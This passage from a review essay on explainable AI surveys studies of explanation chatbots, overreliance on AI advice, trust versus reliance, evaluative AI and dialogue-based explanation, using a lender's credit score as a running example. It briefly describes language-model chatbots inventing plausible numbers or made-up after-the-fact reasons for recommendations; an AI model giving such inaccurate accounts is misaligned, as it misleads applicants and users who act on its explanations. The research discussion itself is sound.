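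The experiment also had no group whose chatbot went straight to the fourth step, because that approach had already failed in the interviews. The results therefore show that supplying an answer works better than only saying what is missing, but the evidence for how much the third step adds to the fourth still comes only from nine interviews. The researchers also left counterfactuals out of the experiment, although most of the people they interviewed had misread them.

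### What people asked, and what they felt

Participants typed about 12 questions each, and 77.5% of these were out of scope. A lender would probably see a lower share, because participants were told to find out what they could and couldn't learn from the explanation, and the chatbot suggested questions. The figure is also approximate, because a language model sorted the questions. The topics of the questions may be more useful to a designer than the share. With feature importance, the most common out-of-scope topic was what to change, and with ICE curves it was which features mattered most. A lender without a chatbot could address the first of these in a printed note: "These numbers don't show what would get you approved. For that, see the next paragraph."

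The three groups gave similar ratings for how easy the explanation was to understand. A maker who relied on that rating would have missed an improvement that more than doubled people's scores on out-of-scope questions. With feature importance, people who were told only what was missing rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. The full Navigator removed this effect.

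In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) relied only on participants' own ratings. They showed 128 participants seven visual explanations, including a heatmap of a faulty circuit board and a chart of a patient's heart attack risk, each with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Results were similar for the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools.

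The researchers asked participants no questions that had correct answers, so someone who misread a chart but felt more confident would have counted as a success. The texts also did more than explain how to read the charts. They were written by a language model that the researchers had told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text on the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That gives even a reader who ignores the heatmap a reason to trust the system. Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that one caused the other.

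### Earlier conversational systems

A few earlier experiments did test understanding. For *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues taught people about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report with all the available explanations. The other chose questions from a list and saw the answers in a chat window. The group that chose questions was later significantly better at predicting the model's output without help, although the two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

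The participants who improved most had asked more about the effect of changing a single feature, which an ICE curve shows. Yet both they and those who improved least rated this kind of explanation the least useful. A chatbot that learned from such ratings could drop the explanations that helped people most, though keener participants may just have asked more questions and learned more.

Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their predictions with "work-life balance", a made-up feature that had no effect on the model. This was meant to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it may also have removed some who had tried and misunderstood. The benefit also may not come from conversation, because participants chose questions from a list and couldn't type their own. Choosing from a list may help because it makes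 people think about what they don't know, or because they don't have to read everything at once.

In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let people type whatever they liked. Sixty participants studied explanations of image classifiers. Then 20 talked to a language model trained for such conversations, 20 talked to an ordinary version of the same model, and 20 read further material alone. The specially trained model improved comprehension and trust the most, and helped people most in choosing the best of several classifiers from the explanations alone. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the groups were small.

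*Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan chatbot that offered follow-ups after an explanation. A follow-up could add to the explanation, replace it, or check it by another method, for example by comparing a counterfactual with similar past applications. The 29 people who had follow-ups were generally more satisfied than the 25 who didn't, and spent about 18 minutes on the task, compared with 13 for the other group. The researchers didn't test understanding. A replacement also may not tell users why the original explanation couldn't answer their question. The Navigator adds that step.

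### Following wrong advice

The longest series of comparisons, from Delft University of Technology, examined how people used an AI system's advice. Aishwarya (2023), in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, asked 245 people to judge ten loan applicants. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then saw the system's advice and decided again. The system was right about seven applicants and wrong about three.

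*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. The others also had explanations, through a dashboard, a chatbot with set questions, or a version of that chatbot that referred to the features participants had based their own decision on. The study added 61 people who could type questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

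The researchers counted how often people who were right at first stayed right when the system disagreed, and how often people who were wrong at first switched to the system's correct answer:

| Source of explanations | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with set questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
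| Chatbot adapted to the person | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every way of presenting explanations made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. This is overreliance, which means acting on a system's output when one shouldn't. Final accuracy hardly changed, because people became more accurate on some of the applicants the system judged correctly and less accurate on those it got wrong. Applicants whom the system wrongly refuses are still worse off, because their only protection is a clerk who disagrees with it.

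The chatbots with set questions did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any of these measures, so the experiment gives little reason to think that conversation alone causes overreliance. People using the GPT-4 chatbot kept their right answers less often than people using the dashboard, but He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after the original experiment, so this comparison is weaker than one between groups randomly assigned from the start. The percentages are also rough, because each person received only three pieces of wrong advice and could resist it only where their first answer was right.

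The GPT-4 group also scored lower on the researchers' test of understanding than the other groups that received explanations. The test compared the three features that participants said had influenced their decision with the model's ranking, so it partly measures agreement with the model. A clerk could understand that the model relies on income and still give more weight to something else.

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that fluent conversation made it stronger. This is a plausible guess, as they didn't measure the illusion directly by asking people to rate their understanding before and after a test. The Navigator might have the same problem, because its users learned to recognise the limits of an explanation but never had to accept or reject a system's advice. Knowing what a chart can't show might make clerks more careful,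 or a helpful chatbot might make them more trusting. A lender should find out by including some wrong refusals when it tests the chatbot with its clerks.

### Where the numbers should come from

A chatbot's language model is separate from the model that scores the applicants. If the refused applicant asks what would happen after closing two loans, a language model without access to the lender's formula can only produce a plausible answer. It might reply, "That should be enough for approval," when the score would be 42 and the lender would still refuse.

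The Navigator avoids this by dividing the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model interprets the question and chooses an operation from a fixed list, such as "recompute the score after these changes". The program runs that operation on the scoring model with the applicant's data, and the language model puts the result into words. Anyone who doubts the 42 can rerun the operation to check it.

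Filtering out false statements is a weaker safeguard. Zhang and colleagues regard invented statements as a major concern for conversational explanations, so they trained a detector on 1,500 true and false sentences about machine learning and used it to clean their chatbot's training data. It classified 79.5% of new sentences correctly. Such a detector can help a chatbot explain what a baseline is, but it can't check whether 42 is the right score for this applicant. The language model in the experiment by Truss and colleagues read the charts as images, so if it misread a bar, the mistake could appear in its text.

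An answer can be bad even when its numbers are correct. When Xuan and colleagues checked 100 questions people had asked the Navigator, it had chosen a suitable operation for 83. In the other 17 cases, people could have received an accurate answer to a question they hadn't asked. The GPT-4 chatbot at Delft also took its explanations from separate tools, but its users were the least likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice.

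The wording around the numbers in an explanation can also mislead. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that tells a father it recommended family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. The reason fits the conversation so well that he doesn't question it, but he can't tell whether his remark influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant made up the reason afterwards. The paper presents scenarios rather than an experiment, but a lender's chatbot could invent reasons in the same way.

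The lender can reduce these risks by showing the program's output beside the chatbot's sentence: "Four open loans: 30. Two open loans: 42. Approval: 50." An applicant can then see which calculation the chatbot ran and notice if it was the wrong one. If the applicant asks something no calculation can answer, such as why open loans should count against anyone, the chatbot should say that it can't answer and pass the question to someone at the lender who can.

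## Judging whether users' trust is warranted

A clerk who understands the lender's score may still follow it when it is wrong, or ignore it when it is right. Developers often test for this by asking users how much they trust the system, and treat higher ratings as a sign that the explanation works. But an accurate explanation of a bad system should lower users' trust in that system.

### Trust and reliance

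*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. This common definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people use automated systems. Atf and Lewis add that people willingly make themselves vulnerable to the actions of whoever or whatever they trust.

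Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A clerk who follows a score because their manager insists on it relies on the score but may not trust it, while another clerk may say they trust the score and then overrule it. Röber and colleagues counted how often people let a model price a house for them and called the result "demonstrated trust", but this count measures reliance.

Questionnaires about trust measure only users' attitudes. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists typical questions from medical studies, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" A doctor can truthfully answer yes whether the system is excellent or dangerous, so the answer doesn't show whether that trust is warranted.

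In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) uses a distinction by Alon Jacovi and colleagues between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if it is based on how trustworthy the system is for the task, so it should change when the system gets better or worse. The lender could test whether its clerks' trust is warranted by training some of them on past applications with a deliberately worse score and equally polished explanations. If these clerks trusted the worse score as much as their colleagues trusted the usual one, their trust would not be based on the score's quality.

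*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) contrasts "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, with "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Announcing only that the score is right 83% of the time would be trust enforcement. Publishing the four counts from the lender's trial would be closer to trust empowerment.

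### One hundred outputs

Suppose the lender asks its clerks to judge 100 past applications whose right outcome it knows. The score is right about 80 of them. The lender compares how clerks use the score with and without an explanation:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All outputs accepted | 70 | 90 |
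| Correct choices | 70 | 74 |

A choice is correct if the clerk accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. Clerks made 70 correct choices without the explanation (60 + 10) and 74 with it (72 + 2). Acceptances rose by 20, but correct choices by only four. Accepting every output would have resulted in 80 correct choices.

Clerks also lost their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. At first they accepted 75% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With the explanation they accepted 90% of each, so they would have done equally well on average by accepting 90% of outputs at random. They made four more correct choices because they agreed more often with a system that is usually right.

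With the explanation, clerks rejected 12 fewer correct outputs but accepted 8 more wrong ones. Adding the explanation therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

A better explanation might lead clerks to accept 72 right outputs and only four wrong ones. Acceptance would rise only from 70 to 76, but correct choices would rise to 88, more than the score gets right alone. A maker who looked only at acceptance would prefer the worse explanation.

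### Measuring reliance more closely

Agreement with a system isn't always reliance, because a clerk might have made the same decision without it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten used overall counts like those in the table. Another ten used the two measures from the Delft loan experiments, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023: how often people switch from a wrong answer to the system's right one, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. These measures require people to decide before they see the advice, which may itself change how they use it, so the results may not apply to clerks who normally see the score straight away.

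A lender also needs to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes doing this by revealing the two in separate stages.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by outcomes. An AI might predict that two loan applicants with identical records will both repay, when only one does. Judged by outcomes, a clerk who approved both relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished the applicants at the time. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the clerk accepted advice when the AI could be expected to do better than the clerk. This is a good reason not to blame a clerk for one bad loan. Luck matters less over many applications, so counts of appropriate and inappropriate reliance remain useful for comparing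 two explanations.

Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, and two people who can always tell when it is right. Both accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves. With the AI's help, one person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. People can rely on an AI appropriately and still choose wrongly whenever there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell them which of the others is right.

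### Whether explanations raise trust or improve decisions

Explanations seem to raise trust a little. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the other. They call this correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the scale they use. Results varied considerably between studies. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the analysis can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

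The evidence on decisions comes mainly from two larger analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results. Both report differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

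| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Difference made by explanations | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |

In the 2026 analysis, AI generally helped people, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

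In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one series of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a lender might gain more by training its clerks to assess loans than by rewriting the AI's explanations.

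*Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers. That meta-analysis also found that adding explanations to an AI's output made no significant difference to performance.

The newer link between explanations and larger gains is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The researchers report the link only for the gain over people working alone. That gain can grow just because people follow a good system more often, as the clerks did in the invented example.

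*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment that compared the same kind of advice with and without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and did not measurably reduce people's ability to overrule wrong advice. The gain was only just statistically significant, so the true effect could be close to zero.

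### Why explanations seldom reveal mistakes

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people must either believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, they can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Most explanations don't allow such a check. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight a sentence praising the special effects, even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. Readers can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review.

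Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people who received the AI's advice with an explanation did not outperform both the AI alone and people working alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other five were clear successes, and they were the only results in which the explanation let people check the AI's answer. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and the successes mostly involved mazes and factual questions.

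An explanation may expose an obvious flaw in an AI's answer even if people can't use it to confirm that the answer is right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because the AI's reason for it is bad.

The lender's explanation lets a clerk check the arithmetic and notice impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with twelve years of credit history. But no explanation, not even a perfectly accurate account of the formula, lets the clerk check whether the applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than knowing how the AI reached it.

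People also have to think checking is worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they were judging the mood of a tweet.

### Making people decide first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes "cognitive forcing", in which a clerk, for example, might have to record a decision before seeing the system's score.

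Miller describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested three versions of this idea. People who used them followed wrong recommendations slightly less often than people who had ordinary explanations, but they did not perform significantly better overall, and they liked these versions least. Following fewer wrong recommendations may not improve overall performance, because people who become more sceptical may also reject more good advice. If the lender's clerks accepted six fewer wrong outputs and six fewer right ones, they would still make 74 correct choices.

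*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The reasoning is that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them, but may read more critically when they have doubts. This could lead people to reject fewer correct outputs. However, a clerk may have good reason to distrust the score, for example because the applicant recently moved from abroad. An explanation that only supports the score could then lead the clerk to drop a sound objection.

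### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller wants many systems to stop making recommendations. He imagines two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

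He argues that current explanations, including contrastive ones, resemble Bluster. For example, "We refused this applicant instead of approving them because of four open loans" gives the clerk reasons only for refusing. Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor must choose between seven diagnoses for a mark on a patient's skin. The system highlights three likely diagnoses without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the findings in favour, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and those against, such as itchiness and an asymmetric shape.

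Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a statistical measure called weight of evidence. The measure compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight = log (share when true / share when false)

Suppose 10% of the lender's past borrowers who repaid had at least four open loans, compared with 30% of those who didn't repay. Having at least four then has a weight of log(10/30), or about −1.1, which is evidence against repayment. If 60% of those who repaid had at least five years of credit history, compared with 40% of those who didn't, that history has a weight of about +0.4. The system should show the clerk both weights but leave the clerk to add them, because the sum would turn them back into something like a score.

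In experiments, Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system with this approach than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. But they were slightly more likely than people who received recommendations to underuse good information. The results are promising, but Miller helped to test his own proposal, and one set of experiments can't show that the approach works for most decisions. Le, Miller and other members of the team also built a tool, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), that gives evidence for and against different diagnoses based on skin images.

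Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI takes more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. The lender's clerks probably couldn't use it for every small loan, but they could use it for appeals, where they have promised to reconsider the application without the score.

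### Whether trust needs an explanation

Some philosophers argue that people can reasonably trust an AI system without any explanation of how it works. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets out several of these arguments and replies to them:

- **Robbins** argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. That person could write those reasons into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons without being able to write complete rules. For example, most people can recognise good driving but couldn't specify it in full.
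- **London** points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He thinks people should judge AI as they judge drugs, by tested results. Buijsman replies that doctors can still explain why they chose aspirin, and that an AI system which makes decisions takes over the doctor's role rather than the drug's.
- **Durán and Jongsma** argue that any tool for explaining a model needs an explanation of its own, and so on without end. They would base trust on the reliability of the process. Buijsman responds that some explanations don't lead to this regress. A counterfactual, for example, correctly identifies a change that alters the output.

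These replies show that explanations can be useful, but they don't refute the case for relying on a good record. If the lender's score had performed well in a large independent trial, a clerk could reasonably trust it without knowing the formula. Such a record is part of a functional explanation, so the arguments of London and of Durán and Jongsma mainly count against requiring a transparent explanation. But a record of overall performance gives the clerk the same assurance about every applicant, including newcomers, whom the score often underrates. It also gives a refused applicant no way to find a mistake in their own case.

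*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that demanding full transparency would hold AI to a higher standard than people. A radiologist can point to signs of Alzheimer's disease on a scan and cite years of accurate diagnoses, but can't list everything in their mind that influenced the conclusion. Peters's argument concerns AI in science, and he doesn't think reliability alone is enough. He also wants experts to validate the systems and developers to provide sufficiently faithful explanations of them.

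Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, make a different argument, that people sometimes have to trust because explaining takes too long. They model an explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows N concepts, of which the listener shares K, and tries them one at a time until one connects the new idea to something the listener already knows. In the simplest version, the average number of attempts is

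N / (K + 1)

If two of 300 concepts are shared, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 if 29 are shared. Each attempt takes time, and each failure can make success look less likely, so both sides may sensibly give up even though they are honest, motivated and share some concepts.

The model shows that explanation can fail even under good conditions, but calling that failure "inevitable" is too strong. The model's explainer has to find out which concepts the listener shares by trying them, whereas a clerk can shorten the search by asking what the applicant already understands. Truong and colleagues themselves consider trust an inferior substitute, because people who accept something on trust can't adapt it or apply it independently. They also worry that language models will produce convincing but false explanations, and that people will then stop asking for real ones.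 They recommend that AI systems build a separate track record for each kind of task, in a form that others can verify.

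## Dialogue between makers and users

A good track record can justify trusting a system, but users can't learn from it how the maker will treat them when the system fails. Bao and Zeng think makers have to show this by talking to users. They argue that contrastive, functional and transparent explanations all fail to give users sufficient grounds for trust, and they propose a "ritual dialog framework", a lasting, structured exchange between an AI system's makers and its users.

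### The ritual dialog framework

Bao and Zeng's objections to the three kinds of explanation have in common that the maker can avoid responsibility. They add, citing research by Biessmann and Treu, that users have difficulty telling human-written explanations from machine-generated ones, and so have reason to fear deception. Talking to the maker should ease that fear.

They take the idea of ritual from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu people of central Africa. On their reading of Turner, a ritual is a practice through which a community establishes or symbolises a social reality. At a wedding, for example, the guests learn little they didn't know, but the couple make a commitment in front of them. Similarly, a meeting between a lender and its applicants could matter even if nobody learned anything new about the formula.

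Bao and Zeng accept this consequence. They put completing the dialogue before understanding, and by understanding they mean the users' grasp of the makers, not of the model. They say makers should tell users how the system came about, including why they chose certain data and what difficulties they met. The lender's credit manager might explain how the lender settled on a bar of 50 and what it tried before. Bao and Zeng expect this to show goodwill over a long period, but they don't expect it to make the model more transparent.

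The framework has four conditions:

- **A shared goal.** Maker and users must want the same thing from the dialogue.
- **Willingness.** Both must choose to take part.
- **The capacity to continue.** The maker in particular must be able to keep the dialogue going.
- **The ability to anticipate.** People in conversation predict what the other will say next and revise their predictions as they listen. Bao and Zeng think trust develops through this process, and not only once it is over.

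The lender's trial suggests a goal that lender and applicant could share, as the first condition requires, even though one wants profit and the other wants a loan. Of the 300 applicants the model would have refused, 135 repaid, and at €200 a loan the lender would have given up €27,000 by refusing them. Both sides would gain from finding these people. They would still disagree about the threshold for approval, because lending to all 300 would cost the lender €138,000. A dialogue can start with how to find the applicants who would repay, as long as both sides acknowledge that disagreement.

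Bao and Zeng are right that some of what users need to know is about the maker. An applicant can't learn from the formula who set the threshold or whether anyone will listen to a complaint. But knowing about the maker is a poor substitute for knowing about the system. A sincere credit manager can have a bad model, and an applicant could rightly believe the manager is sincere and still not know which loans to close.

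### Whether dialogue earns trust

Bao and Zeng's framework is plausible but doesn't yet have evidence of its own. They report no trial of it, and they leave makers to work out which rituals would suit their users. Their central claim is testable, though. If dialogue helps users understand a maker, it should make them better at predicting what the maker will do. A lender could test this by asking participants and non-participants how it will respond to a particular complaint, then comparing their answers.

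A bigger worry is that a show of goodwill can win trust that the maker doesn't deserve. Friendly meetings are easy to arrange, and a framework that values the performance of dialogue above its content seems well suited to public relations. Bao and Zeng want the maker's purpose to be wholly on the side of users, which few companies could honestly promise. Researchers who favour social approaches to explanation recognise the danger, and their handbook, *Social Explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), contains a chapter called *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* (Alpsancar and Klenk, 2026).

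The best reply to the objection that makers can fake goodwill is that it is harder to fake for years than briefly. A maker that repeatedly answers objections will make promises, and users can see whether it keeps them. Trust based on that record is warranted in the sense that it would fall if the maker behaved worse. But this reply defends a stricter framework than Bao and Zeng's, which asks for long-term commitment. A commitment protects users only if someone writes down the promises and checks whether the maker kept them.

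Dialogue also becomes less practical as the number of users grows. A lender that receives 50,000 applications a year could talk with each applicant for ten minutes using about 8,300 hours of staff time, or five full-time employees, which is affordable. For a chatbot with 100 million users, ten minutes each would take nearly 17 million hours and about 10,000 employees. Most of these employees would have had no part in designing the system, so users would be getting to know support staff rather than the system's makers.

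However, a ritual can matter to people who do not take part in it. Most people never attend a trial, but open courts let anyone see how judges reach their decisions. A maker could similarly hold a dialogue with a small group and publish a record of it. People outside the group would rely on that record, so it has to include the objections that the maker rejected.

### Explaining as a joint activity

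In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) also treat explaining as a dialogue, but they want the listener to understand the thing explained and be able to act on it. They criticise XAI research for treating listeners as passive. Even personalised explanations usually depend on characteristics the system records in advance, such as expertise, when they should respond to changes in the listener's understanding during the conversation.

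They imagine a job seeker for whom an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training. This person may want a justification, or may accept the advice and want to know what to do next. Often neither side knows at the start what needs explaining, so they have to settle it together. Rohlfing and colleagues call this co-construction, and describe it with three quantities that change over time:

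- C(t) is what the listener understands at time t.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t), since nobody can observe another person's understanding directly.
- G(t) is what the explainer wants the listener to understand.

The explainer acts on the difference between G(t) and M(t). *Monitoring* means watching the listener for signs that improve the estimate M(t). *Scaffolding* means adjusting the help to close that difference. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults teach children. The adult gives just enough support for the child to manage a task and later withdraws it.

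Suppose a clerk tells the refused applicant that closing three loans and waiting a year would bring approval. The applicant replies, "Good, I'll start with the oldest one." The clerk learns that the applicant doesn't know closing an old account might shorten their credit history, so M(t) changes. So does G(t), because the applicant now needs to know which loans to close as well as how many. The clerk could work through one loan with the applicant and then ask them to judge the next one themselves.

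M(t) is only an estimate, and listeners can unintentionally mislead the explainer. Rohlfing and colleagues note that listeners feel pressure to show that they have understood, so a clerk will learn more about what a listener has understood by asking "What will you do first?" than by asking "Is that clear?" The pressure may be lower with a machine. In one study that Rohlfing and colleagues cite, students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher.

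Explaining is also a social practice, with roles and routines that exist before any particular conversation. Rohlfing and colleagues adopt an analysis by the linguist Miriam Morek, who divides explaining into five tasks: establish that the topic is relevant, settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the explanation, and move on to other talk. At a lender's counter, the clerk usually decides when the explanation is over. If the clerk ends it before the applicant has been able to say what puzzles them, the explanation may be accurate but fail to address their question. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that their formal description leaves out these roles and the power that comes with them, which are central concerns for Bao and Zeng.

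### Experiments on monitoring and scaffolding

People work better together when they can monitor each other. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, cited by Rohlfing and colleagues, pairs who couldn't do so made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But the task wasn't an explanation, and it doesn't follow that a machine can monitor people well enough to help. Rohlfing leads Transregio 318, a research programme at Bielefeld and Paderborn universities that has been investigating this since 2021.

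In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025), people spent up to 15 minutes learning about a board game, black holes or sleep from the language model Llama 3.1. For some people, the researchers told the model only to act as an explainer. For others, they also told it to monitor and scaffold, and defined both terms. The table shows the averages for the 277 people in the analysis.

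| | Basic instructions | Told to monitor and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model involved them (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Their own understanding (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

People noticed significantly more effort by the model to involve them, but on average they did not learn significantly more from it. Fichtel and colleagues found more high scores among people who had the extra dialogue, and suggest that it helped some of them. There were also more low scores in this group, so the dialogue may have hindered others.

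The model adapted its explanations to people's understanding inconsistently. In 14 conversations where people showed they hadn't understood, its next explanations tended to become easier to read when the topic was sleep or black holes, but about 38% harder on one measure when it was the board game. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may adapt better. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a dialogue by whether users felt involved.

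In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (Groß, Richter and colleagues, 2025), a robot told 30 people how to prepare medicines on a touchscreen for imaginary patients. Half heard only plain instructions, such as "Crush the pill." For the other half, the robot used their eye movements and earlier mistakes to choose among several forms of instruction, including "Do not break the pill, crush it" and versions with a hesitant "mhm". This second group made 86 errors, compared with 112 in the first group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065).

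Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the second group heard instructions that were more varied as well as adapted. No group heard equally varied instructions in random order, so the variety alone might have helped. The adaptation also seems to have failed at times. When the robot judged people to be distracted and mistaken, it said only what not to do, and they made errors 38% of the time, compared with 35% for people in the same state who heard plain instructions.

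These results fit the wider evidence. In a study by Mindlin and colleagues, participants learned more by choosing questions than by reading a report. Mindlin and colleagues cite earlier findings that interactive explanations can improve users' scores on tests of understanding but take longer and leave users less satisfied. They also cite research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently do better than fixed ones.

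Two experiments from 2026 examined what people say when explaining a technical object. In *Navigating the dual nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), 72 people took part in explanations of the board game Quarto. The listeners were working with the researchers and pretended to be interested either in how the game is built or in what matters when playing it. Explainers noticed the second interest and responded to it, raising the share of statements about purpose and significance from 28% to 40%. Most of what they said still concerned pieces and rules. This is less surprising because, according to TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning*, they had to prepare the listener to win, which requires knowing the rules.

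The follow-up, *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), tested what listeners learned. Trained assistants explained the game to 104 students, focusing on how it is built, on its purpose and strategy, or on both. Students who heard both scored a little under half a standard deviation higher than the other two groups combined at choosing moves in sample positions (p = 0.030), but they knew no more about the game.

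This gives some support for combining transparent and functional explanations when people have to act on what they learn. A lender could explain that each loan takes off 6 points because borrowers with more loans repaid less often. The evidence is weak, though. Comparing all three groups separately showed no significant difference, and the test of choosing moves had only six questions, which didn't consistently measure a single skill. Explanations of how the game is built were also much shorter than the combined ones, at about four and a half minutes compared with seven and a half.

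Emotions complicate monitoring further. The programme's newsletter, *Erklärungen gemeinsam entwickeln* (TRR 318, 2026), reports that people with moderate emotional arousal judged AI advice more critically than people who were very calm or very agitated. It also reports preliminary findings that stress sometimes changes how people express understanding. A clerk talking to someone who has just been refused a loan should therefore be cautious about taking a nod as agreement.

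None of these experiments had users talk with the people who made an AI system. They test parts of what Rohlfing and colleagues propose, but not Bao and Zeng's claim about trust in makers.

### Showing what other people did

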